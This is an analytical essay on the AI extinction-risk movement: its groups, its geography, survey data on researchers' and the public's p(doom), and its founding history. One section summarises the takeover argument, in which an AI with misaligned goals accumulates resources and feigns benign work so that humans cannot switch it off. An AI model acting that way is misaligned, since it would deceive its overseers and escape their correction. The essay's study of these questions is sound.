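# Why Worry about AI Extinction Clusters in Silicon Valley, Oxford and London, and How the Movement Works as a Group

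## Who the movement is and what is claimed about it

The AI-risk movement consists of people and organisations that aim to prevent artificial intelligence from causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Its members include philosophers, programmers, company researchers, charity staff and street protesters. Many can give a figure for what they call p(doom), the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

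For years they argued mostly among themselves. They reached a much larger public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning on social media. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 100 million views within days. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as readers learned that leading researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10% or 20%, and sometimes far higher.

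The movement is made up of several groups of people, though observers often describe it as one. They often say its members live mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford and London, and some go further and call it a tribe or a faith.

### Rationalists, effective altruists, researchers and protesters

The rationalists are a community that grew around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and his internet forum, LessWrong. They want to reason better, which for them means correcting their own biases and putting probabilities on their beliefs, and they feared AI long before most people had given it a thought. Yudkowsky began as an optimist about the technology. By 2023 he was writing in *Time* that if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected every human being to die shortly afterwards. Not all rationalists go so far. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is one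 of the community's main meeting places, has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, according to one of his critics, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

Effective altruism is a movement, begun largely in Oxford, that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members care more about malaria or farm animals than about AI. But the movement brought a good deal of money and talent into early AI safety research, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Many of the best-known people in that field still speak at effective altruist conferences and share donors.

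AI safety researchers do this work for a living, some at nonprofits and universities and others at the companies that build the most powerful systems. Alex Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes one from each group. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Buck Shlegeris, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI systems with the wrong goals will have ended normal life for his readers, by killing or enslaving them or through a resulting war or plague. Researchers inside and outside the companies often entered the field the same way. Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk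 seriously. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that spending produced a supply of recruits for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

Protest and campaign groups came later. PauseAI, founded in Utrecht in 2023, wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show they are safe. Stop AI, from Oakland, California, wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do whatever a human mind can. Their crowds are small. Transformer estimated that a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Video has reached far more people. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI, another campaign group, had about 8,000 views across its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million for a single collaboration it paid for.

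Some people are active in more than one of these groups. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, the organisation most closely tied to Yudkowsky. He and Yudkowsky wrote a bestseller about AI and extinction, and he spoke at the March protest. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, calls the "doomer" camp and the rationalists "distinct but overlapping", a description that would fit any two of the groups.

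People in the movement also disagree with each other. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) recorded a conversation at an October 2026 picnic for a couple of dozen people from start-ups, large technology companies, nonprofits and activist groups. The organiser had picked a San Francisco park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI because of its location. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, called safety an engineering problem. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI, strongly disagreed and wanted advanced development to stop completely. Matthew Khoriaty, a fellow at a safety nonprofit, took a position between them. He wanted the companies to be heavily regulated and held liable, as the law might treat people who keep dangerous animals. Some of the people most worried about AI are also building it. Daniel Filan,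 a researcher at the evaluation group METR, has compared this to people deeply worried about the climate having founded the three biggest oil companies.

Other critics of AI stand outside the movement. Researchers in what journalists call AI ethics study harms such as bias and surveillance, and many of them regard talk of extinction as science fiction that distracts from those harms. Neighbours who fight new data centres have other worries. At a left-wing critic's book talk, Wennerberg asked why these protesters and the activists worried about extinction had so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. Accelerationists oppose all of these groups. They want AI developed as fast as possible and regard the AI-risk movement as an obstacle.

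### The argument for extinction

Members of the movement reason roughly as follows. AI systems keep getting better at almost every kind of mental work, and nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop at the human level. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, bases this claim on the record of OpenAI's GPT models, each generation of which has outdone the one before. More capable systems will also be more agentic, meaning better able to take long sequences of actions towards distant goals without supervision. Developers instil goals through training, which can go wrong. The reward may fail to capture what the developers wanted, or the system may learn a goal that fits the training examples but differs from the intended one in other situations. *What Is AI Safety?* (Jacqueline Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises why a wrong goal would be dangerous, an argument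 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. Resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all tend to accumulate them, at people's expense. The system would not need to be malicious. In the standard example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips treats human beings as raw material or an obstruction. People could not count on switching the system off because, as the blogger Sean Goedecke puts it, an AI able to build a super-plague could also pretend to be curing cancer. If such a system came into conflict with humanity, humanity would lose control of its future and might die out.

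### Why "doomer" misleads, and who counts as a member

Opponents and headline writers call people who accept this argument, or part of it, doomers. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry on the reference site AISafety.info, lists three very different opinions that the word is used for: that extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, that it is highly probable but still worth fighting, and that it is inevitable. Many heads of AI companies hold the first opinion, and Yudkowsky holds the second. Hardly anyone working on AI risk holds the third, although it is the one "doomer" most naturally suggests.

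Few members call themselves doomers. One person TechTarget interviewed had never heard anyone in AI safety do so. The journalist Garrison Lovely used the word in an article, but when he introduced that article in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, he conceded that many of his subjects would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety. Hostile writers apply the label more broadly. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* counts both effective altruists who would like to halt AI and Anthropic, which sells it, as "AI Doomers", on the ground that both want the right people in charge. Some rationalists object to the label because they think an estimate of risk should change with the evidence, and calling someone a doomer turns the estimate into an identity, which is harder to give up.

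"AI safety" is a politer name for the movement, but it covers too many people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a simple definition: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. That includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They acknowledge that many people in the field talk and act as if it were really about preventing catastrophe from future systems, which they think is a mistake.

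Under their definition, a person can work in the field without holding the belief. For example, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru is one of the fiercest critics of the extinction argument, but her 2018 study with Joy Buolamwini measured bias in commercial face-analysis software, which is clearly harm reduction. The narrower usage would exclude her but include an engineer who tests whether a chatbot's filters hold up against hostile users, even if that engineer has no opinion about extinction.

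Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, is the opposite case, someone who holds the belief without belonging to the movement. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk, according to Fortune. He came to his fear after a career in universities and at Google, without needing LessWrong or an effective altruist group. Lovely nevertheless lists him among the movement's biggest names. That is reasonable if speaking out makes someone a member, but much less so if membership means the jobs, friendships, conferences and shared houses that connect other members.

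Agreeing with the movement's policies does not make someone a member either. At the picnic, Gunasekaran wanted countries to cooperate in slowing AI down, but thought recent hacking incidents were reason enough "without even talking about the end of the world". The rationalists themselves draw no firm boundary. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* specifically addressed readers who thought they were "not really a rationalist".

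A poll of the public measures belief, a survey of forum users measures something closer to belonging to the movement, and a count of safety staff measures employment, so one figure may be high while another is low.

### Three separate claims

The first claim about the movement is that the worry is more concentrated in the Bay Area, Oxford and London than one would expect from the size of those places or of their technology industries. The second is that the belief is a shibboleth, a phrase or opinion that people profess to show that they belong. Critics who claim this need not accuse anyone of lying, since a sincere belief can also signal membership, but they must show that people profess it partly in order to belong, or that insiders use it to tell friends from strangers. The third claim, which concerns religion, is that members have sacralised their task, meaning that they have set it apart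 from ordinary trade-offs and treat it as binding on the group.

Worry about AI extinction could be concentrated in a few places, serve as a badge of membership, or be held sacred, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. Commentators tend to treat evidence for one as proof of all three. A shared house full of worried programmers in Berkeley, for example, would be evidence about place and little else. Petroleum geologists cluster in Houston because the oil companies are there, and their views on reservoir pressure aren't a show of loyalty. Fans of a television series recognise one another by a catchphrase on every continent, but they don't hold it sacred. Almost everyone treats the bodies of the dead as sacred, so doing so doesn't identify anyone as a member of a particular group.

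Each claim needs its own evidence, because one could be true without the others. The AI-risk movement might be tightly clustered but quite ordinary in its group life, like the geologists, or scattered across the internet but full of badges of membership. The claims could also all be true, and could even reinforce one another, since people who live close together have more chances to notice who says the right things.

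### Origins and truth

None of the three claims bears directly on whether AI will kill anyone. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from or why people hold it is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé was right that benzene has a ring structure, even though he said the idea came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail.

The fallacy is easy to commit in this subject. Ruby Thelot, writing for the Social Science Research Council, compares warnings about AI with older prophecies of apocalypse and finds the same pattern of transformation and redemption. Thelot then infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". The likeness may be real, but it doesn't refute any step of the extinction argument, and anyone who wants to dismiss the warnings has to find the step that fails. Similarly, many accelerationists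 stand to make money from fast progress, but that doesn't make their arguments weaker.

The origins of a belief do affect how much weight the agreement of many believers deserves. Most people cannot check the technical argument and have to go partly by who accepts it. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds on a claim, and each expert is 1.5 times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. If ten experts endorse it after judging independently, the odds rise to about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. If nine of the ten merely adopted the first expert's view, the ten endorsements reflect only one judgement, and the outsider should stop at 60%.

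A selection effect, a pattern produced by who joins or stays in a group, can weaken the evidence further. People who think the danger is small seldom apply for jobs preventing it or attend conferences about it. A poll of those who do would therefore find a high average p(doom) whether or not the danger was real, so an outsider could learn very little from their agreement.

If people agree because they copied each other or joined a group that already shared their view, their agreement is only weak evidence for the claim, but it is not evidence against it. An outsider who learned that every member had picked up the belief from a friend would still have to judge the arguments. Hinton's opinion deserves more weight than another LessWrong reader's to the extent that he reached it independently. The same test applies to researchers who dismiss the risk, since their colleagues, employers and reading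 may have shaped their views too.

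## How concentrated the worry is

Critics usually name two or three places as centers of the worry. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, described effective altruism as an overwhelmingly white and male movement "based largely out of Oxford University and Silicon valley", with an alarming influence over AI research. Other critics add London. But Gebru was writing about effective altruists, not all of whom belong to the AI-risk movement. Measuring how concentrated that movement is requires separate counts of jobs, members and people who share the belief.

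### Paid work

About 1,100 people worked full time for AI safety organisations in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Some 600 of the 1,100 did technical research and 500 worked on policy and campaigning. Both totals are rough, because they rest on a list of organisations and staff estimates taken mostly from their websites. Some staff at the listed organisations dispute the figures. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley thought it had about 18 technical staff, rather than the 10 listed, and noticed that many Chinese groups were missing. A researcher at a Cambridge centre listed as having 25 people guessed that a quarter of them did relevant work. The list also leaves out university scientists who study safety under another name.

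Even if the true figure were twice as high, this would still be a tiny profession. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) found 165,226 different authors on AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, or about 150 for every person on the safety list.

Most of the technical jobs are in the Bay Area and London. Fourteen technical organisations on the list have 15 or more staff, and together they employ 357 people, about 85% of them at organisations with head offices in one of those two places. Nine organisations, with 203 staff, are based in the Bay Area: Anthropic, OpenAI, Stanford's safety centre, and six smaller organisations in Berkeley and San Francisco, including METR. Three more, with 99 staff, are based in London: Google DeepMind, the British government's AI Security Institute, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive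 behaviour. The other two are a Cambridge University group and Apart Research, whose people work from many countries.

That figure is somewhat high, since not everyone works at head office and small organisations may be more scattered than large ones. But even if all of the fifty-odd smaller organisations were elsewhere, the two places would still have nearly half the technical staff on the list.

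Policy work is more spread out because it follows governments. The European AI Office in Brussels has about 50 people on the list, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington has 20. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford, has 40. PauseAI, from Utrecht, has 20.

The claim about jobs is weakest for Oxford. Its Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom led, closed in 2024, and none of the fourteen largest technical employers has its head office there. People in the field don't count it as a hub. The essay *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists the existing hubs as the Bay Area, Washington and London, meaning places with a concentration of the movement's offices, funders, events and shared housing. It argues for founding more, but also gives reasons not to. Good founders have better uses for their time, new hubs are expensive, and nobody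 wants to open a shared office in a city with no one to fill it. Having everyone close together may also be so useful that drawing people away from the existing hubs would do harm.

Lists that include smaller groups look more international. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations* has 117 entries in 16 countries, close to the total of 113 active organisations used in the staff estimate. But its standards are loose, and it includes at least one company only because a user asked for it. *Join a community*, a page for newcomers, counts about 60 local AI safety groups around the world, mostly in big cities. A weekly meetup needs only a room and a volunteer, so groups will always be spread more evenly than paid jobs.

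Published AI safety research is concentrated in places with strong computer science departments. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a group that tracks scientific publishing, uses a broad definition of AI safety. By that definition, Google, Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, and Stanford produce the most papers. Tsinghua University in Beijing comes fifth, and the rest of the top ten are American. Oxford makes the top ten only in a ranking of highly cited papers.

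### Members

Effective altruists are easier to locate than the rest of the movement because they regularly survey themselves. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* found 6.7% of respondents in London, 5.7% in the Bay Area, 3.8% in Washington and 3.3% in New York. Most respondents lived outside the major hubs. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports a sample of roughly 1,850 for another part of the same survey. If about as many people answered the location question, the survey reached around 125 effective altruists in London and 105 in the Bay Area.

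The Bay Area's share used to be larger. In 2018 Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the survey, counted 234 respondents there, or 9%. By 2020 the Bay Area's share had fallen to 6.3%, while London's fell from 7% to 5.6% before recovering. Elsey and Moss warn against reading much into such changes, because an energetic local organiser can raise a city's numbers by getting everyone to fill in the survey.

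Gebru's choice of Oxford makes more sense given how small the city is. The 2018 survey found 56 respondents there among about 150,000 people, or roughly 37 per 100,000 residents, compared with two in London and three in the Bay Area. In the following year's survey, Rethink Priorities again found that Oxford and Cambridge had the most respondents relative to population. A few dozen people can put almost any small town on this kind of list. Blackpool, an English seaside resort, came third, presumably because effective altruists had opened a hotel there for one another.

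The most committed effective altruists are more concentrated in a few cities than the rest. In 2024, 72% of Oxford's respondents rated themselves as highly engaged, the top category, compared with 49% in London, 51% in Washington and 24% in the United States as a whole. The worldwide rate, calculated from the regional figures, was about 28%, so London had about 7% of all respondents but about 12% of the most engaged. In an earlier round of the survey, the Bay Area, London, Oxford and Cambridge together had almost a third of the most engaged. A visitor who met effective altruists mainly through their offices and conferences would think the movement much more concentrated than the membership figures show.

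Elsey and Moss found that 34% of respondents living in the UK had moved there from another country, compared with 12% in the United States and 62% in Switzerland.

The rationalists also have a census, though fewer people answer it. The 2024 LessWrong census had 279 respondents, down from more than 3,000 in 2016. Of those who named their country, 49% lived in the United States and 7% in the United Kingdom. About 65% had never been to a LessWrong meetup. Most of these people take part in the community by reading a website, which they can do anywhere.

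### Comparing members with AI researchers

The Bay Area and London have many AI researchers of every opinion, so some clustering is expected. Geographers correct for this with a location quotient, which here is a place's share of the movement divided by its share of AI researchers. A quotient of 2 means that the place has twice as many members as its share of AI researchers would predict.

O'Donovan and colleagues also surveyed AI researchers and reported the countries where they worked. The quotients below divide each country's share of effective altruists or LessWrong readers, two stand-ins for the movement, by its share of the surveyed researchers.

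| Country | Share of AI researchers | Share of effective altruists | Quotient | Share of LessWrong respondents | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 34.4% | 1.4 | 49.3% | 2.0 |
| United Kingdom | 11% | 13.5% | 1.2 | 6.9% | 0.6 |
| China | 8% | under 3.5% | under 0.45 | no figure | no figure |

Britain's share of effective altruists is 1.2 times its share of AI researchers (13.5 divided by 11), a smaller excess than one would expect for a movement based in Oxford. Britain has fewer LessWrong readers than its share of AI researchers would predict, although the sample includes only 19 of them. The United States has an excess of both groups. The figure for China is an upper limit. Low- and middle-income countries made up about 7% of the effective altruist sample, and about half of that came from Brazil, India, China and the Philippines.

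All of these surveys reach English speakers most easily. O'Donovan and colleagues offered theirs only in English, so China's real share of AI researchers is probably well above 8%, which would make its quotient even lower. But Chinese researchers who worry about AI are also unlikely to answer a survey for effective altruists, so they may be undercounted too.

National figures are too coarse to test a claim about cities. If, for illustration, a tenth of the world's AI researchers worked in the Bay Area, its 5.7% share of effective altruists would give it a quotient of about 0.6, which means it would have fewer of them than its share of researchers would predict. Its 57% share of the staff at the fourteen largest technical safety organisations would give it a quotient of 5.7. The assumed tenth may be wrong, but whatever the true figure, the Bay Area's share of those jobs is ten times its share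 of effective altruists.

Effective altruists in Britain and America also have similar priorities. Elsey and Moss compared how strongly respondents favoured work on long-term dangers, including AI, over present-day causes such as global poverty. British respondents favoured the long-term work more than Americans did, but by only 0.18 points on a measure where people within each country typically differed from the average by about 1 point.

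### Centres outside the Bay Area, Oxford and London

Boston and neighbouring Cambridge, Massachusetts, had 67 effective altruist respondents in 2018, more than Oxford. Research groups at MIT, Harvard and Northeastern University account for about 32 of the technical safety staff in the 2025 count. Cambridge in England has two research centres that study the future of AI or existential risk, as well as one of the fourteen large technical groups. Critics who say "Oxford" may be using it as shorthand for both Oxford and Cambridge universities.

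Montreal and Toronto have few members but two very prominent believers. Montreal had 11 respondents in the 2018 survey and Toronto had 28. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, works in Montreal and founded the safety nonprofit LawZero in 2025. Hinton spent much of his career in Toronto. Neither city had much of a movement to join, which counts against the idea that people develop the fear only by living in a hub.

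Prague is a smaller case, with 16 survey respondents in 2018 and a research group of about five. Estonia has fewer than 1.5 million people but supplied 1.9% of respondents in 2024, about seven times as many per head as the United Kingdom. That is only about 35 people, though, and Elsey and Moss caution that one keen organiser can inflate the figure for a country that small.

Beijing is the largest omission from the usual accounts of where the worry is concentrated. Even a list that is missing many Chinese groups includes about 23 staff at three organisations there, one of them a research group at Peking University. Tsinghua is also among the top producers of safety papers, which suggests a good deal more activity. It is unclear whether these researchers belong to the AI-risk movement.

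None of these places has nearly as many staff as the Bay Area, but they show that the movement has more than a marginal presence outside Silicon Valley, Oxford and London.

### What AI researchers believe

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a survey. They analysed 4,260 responses from people working in 92 countries. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer, and about 126 of them (3.4%) named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

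The 3.4% probably leaves out some people who share the movement's fear. The coders had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0% of answers), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%), and a researcher afraid of losing control to a machine could have ended up in any of them. All five categories add up to 12%, which is an upper limit on the share with this fear, because the coders could give one answer up to three codes and many of the answers were about something milder than catastrophe. So at least 88% of researchers who answered were most worried about something else.

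The response rate depends on what counts as a response. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% of those invited, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and the analysis includes 4,260 (4.3%). With so few replies, the sample could easily differ from the profession as a whole. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

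AI Impacts, a research group with links to the AI-risk movement, asked a different question and got a result that seems to contradict this one. According to its *FAQ*, the group wrote in 2023 to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Half of them estimated at least a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species.

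The same opinions can produce both results. Suppose a hundred researchers all think there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that AI will flood politics with lies. Every one of them might name the lies as their greatest worry, since they expect to live through them. Extinction would then score zero in the London survey and 5% in the other. Conversely, a researcher who puts extinction at 1% may worry about it more than anything else, because so much would be lost.

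A ranking of top worries is therefore a poor measure of how many people take a danger seriously. A median of 5% also doesn't mean that half the profession is frightened. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them were written from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build machines better than people at every task, which not all researchers expect. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.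 He also doubted that many respondents had done a careful risk analysis before choosing a number. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it, because its questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that it is worth knowing whether AI researchers consider extinction a real possibility, and that at least one survey should include the question. AI Impacts has since defended the survey in more detail. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so few people could have joined to raise concerns about AI. Around 95% of those who answered anything reached the final page, so sceptics did not quit when extinction came up. Most usefully, AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to machines smarter than humans, and found that their median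 was also 5%.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that committed members of the movement swamped the sample, but a weaker one to Dietterich, who objected to the questions. People with no settled view may pick a small round number for any disaster on a questionnaire. A 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues offers some evidence of this. When people first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", their estimates of extinction came out nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated this result, and that a person who means one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%.

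In the 2023 survey, one group of respondents estimated the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment, and another estimated the chance that this would happen specifically because people could not control AI. The median was 5% for the general question and 10% for the narrower one, although the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the general one. The 5% is good evidence that many researchers do not rule out catastrophe, but it is a poor measure of how likely they think it is.

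About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted answered at least one question, and 14% reached the last one, compared with the 5.3% who finished the London survey. AI Impacts offered respondents $50 and sent many reminders, while O'Donovan and colleagues paid nothing. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* doesn't include the results.

Neither survey suggests that researchers near the hubs are more worried than others. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference on any major issue between researchers working in Britain and the rest. AI Impacts compared people by where they had studied as undergraduates. The median estimate was at least 5% for Europe, the United States and Asia, and those who had studied in Asia gave higher figures than average. They were also less likely to reply, so a representative sample would probably have been slightly more worried. A national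 average could still hide a cluster in London, and someone who studied in Beijing may now work in Palo Alto. But if the worry had spread from California and Oxford, researchers educated in Asia would probably be less worried than the rest.

Researchers' top worries vary more clearly with their opinions about the technology. Existential risk or alignment was the top worry of 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, compared with 1% of those who did not.

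### What the public believes

Most people have some worries about AI, but few worry most about extinction. When pollsters asked British adults to name, unprompted, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, an estimated 9% mentioned AI. About as many named natural disasters (10%), and far more named pandemics (37%), nuclear weapons (42%) and climate change (58%). Still, 9% of British adults is around five million people, thousands of times the movement's paid staff worldwide, so the great majority of people who think AI might end humanity have never worked for the movement. Most have probably never met anyone who does.

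Surveys find much higher percentages when they ask milder questions. The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and reported that 36% were concerned about humans losing control of AI, down from 67% two years earlier. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But people can want such rules because of fraud or privacy, so the Gallup figure is almost no evidence of worry about extinction.

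The public is also gloomier about AI in general than the people who study it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of adults in a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics.

Few people seem ready to act on extinction specifically. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored highest at 100, followed by job losses at 58 and damage to human relationships at 38, while extinction came last at 14. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation,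 which suggests that they were not simply indifferent to AI.

People may score low on action even if they accept that AI could kill everyone, because they see nothing useful they could do about it. By contrast, they can ask a local council to refuse permission for a planned data centre. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for this reason that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs, relationships and mental health. Protest turnout is consistent with the trial. PauseAI's largest protest so far, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project was dropped.

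The trial and the Seismic survey came before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, so public belief may now be higher. If so, it has probably also become less concentrated, because Coxon's warning reached readers far beyond Silicon Valley, Oxford and London.

The critics are therefore right about jobs, at least on the technical side, where the Bay Area and London have between half and 85% of the staff. They are half right about members. Only about one effective altruist in eight lives in those two places, but the most committed are noticeably more clustered, and Oxford stands out for its size. The critics appear to be wrong about belief. Researchers in Britain worry about the same things as researchers elsewhere, researchers educated in Asia give extinction a higher probability than average, and millions of people with no connection to the movement think AI could end humanity. We still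 need to explain why the offices, and the people who have built their lives around the problem, ended up where they did.

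## A few founders, donors and companies settled there

In the 1990s, several of the people who later built the AI-risk movement knew one another mainly by email. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a teenager who had left high school to teach himself. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg were young Swedish academics, and Eric Drexler was an American engineer famous for his ideas about nanotechnology. All four belonged to the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to extend human life and abilities. Because the group met online, its members could have gathered in any of a dozen cities. The argument that the movement's present locations are an accident is that a few moves and gifts, most of them before 2011, determined where it settled, and that later arrivals had good reasons to follow.

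### Two institutes

In July 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its stated purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute's move from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area to 2 February 2005. By the following winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was matching donations to the institute up to a total of $100,000. In May 2006 it held its first Singularity Summit, at Stanford.

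Recruitment and funding help explain this move. Yudkowsky had told his mailing list in 2003 that he needed "extremely bright programmers", and an organisation that wanted programmers and rich technologists had better prospects near San Francisco than near Atlanta.

Luck played a larger part in Oxford. Bostrom arrived there by 2003 as a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), he had already come across James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who made a documentary featuring Bostrom. When Bostrom learned from another philosopher that Martin meant to pay for research on the future at Oxford, he made his case to the university's fundraisers. Staff later said that Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner where he talked about existential risk. Bostrom can't recall which dinner happened when, and says there was no single turning point.

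In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, its largest gift up to then, and part of the money funded Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute for three years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts the first grant and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, which is less than 2% of the gift. Sandberg worked at the institute almost from the beginning and calls his history an epitaph, so it is hardly neutral. He is most surprised that the institute ever started, because academic funders like research with prestige, a track record and a clear discipline, and Bostrom's project had none of these.

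One of Bostrom's early hires was Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher who had pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 Ord met Will MacAskill, then a graduate student, and the two went on to found Giving What We Can, whose members give 10% of their income to effective charities. It was one of effective altruism's first organisations, and others followed in Oxford.

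The two institutes had close ties from early on. In November 2006 Bostrom's staff helped start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky published many of the essays he became known for. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used those posts to start LessWrong.

### Companies and Californian donors

London became one of the clusters because Demis Hassabis came from there. He grew up in the north of the city, earned a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, and met Shane Legg, a New Zealander who also wanted to build a general artificial intelligence. In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk at MIRI's Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* calls the lecture an alibi, because Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation so that he could have a minute with Thiel, who funded the event. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion*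 (2025) recounts that Yudkowsky introduced them. Thiel invested £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million, and the company opened in the attic of a terraced house across the road from University College.

Hassabis refused to move to California, even after Google bought DeepMind in 2014. *Book Review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, calls London the most contrarian choice possible. Hassabis told Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, that he knew Britain had talented people whom American companies were overlooking, and that he expected to have no competition for them for four or five years. DeepMind's success then created a new cluster, as American investors and technology companies opened offices around it.

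The large donors were mostly in California. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015, and in 2021 some of its staff left to found Anthropic there.

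The British government got involved late, in 2023, when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute in London. The institute could hire people the earlier organisations had trained. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked on AI governance at Bostrom's institute and then at OpenAI.

### How a small lead grows

Path dependence means that early, partly accidental choices fix how something later develops. Mathematicians illustrate it with an urn that holds one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls always settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the first few draws largely determine where. The first draw changes the chance of red from a half to either two thirds or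 one third, while the thousandth changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Researchers choosing a city behave a little like this if they tend to go where their colleagues already are. The economist Alfred Marshall explained in 1890 why people in many trades do so. Workers in a cluster can change employers without moving house, employers can find specialists quickly, and people who meet often share ideas. Safety researchers have another reason to cluster, because it helps to know the few donors who pay for much of the field.

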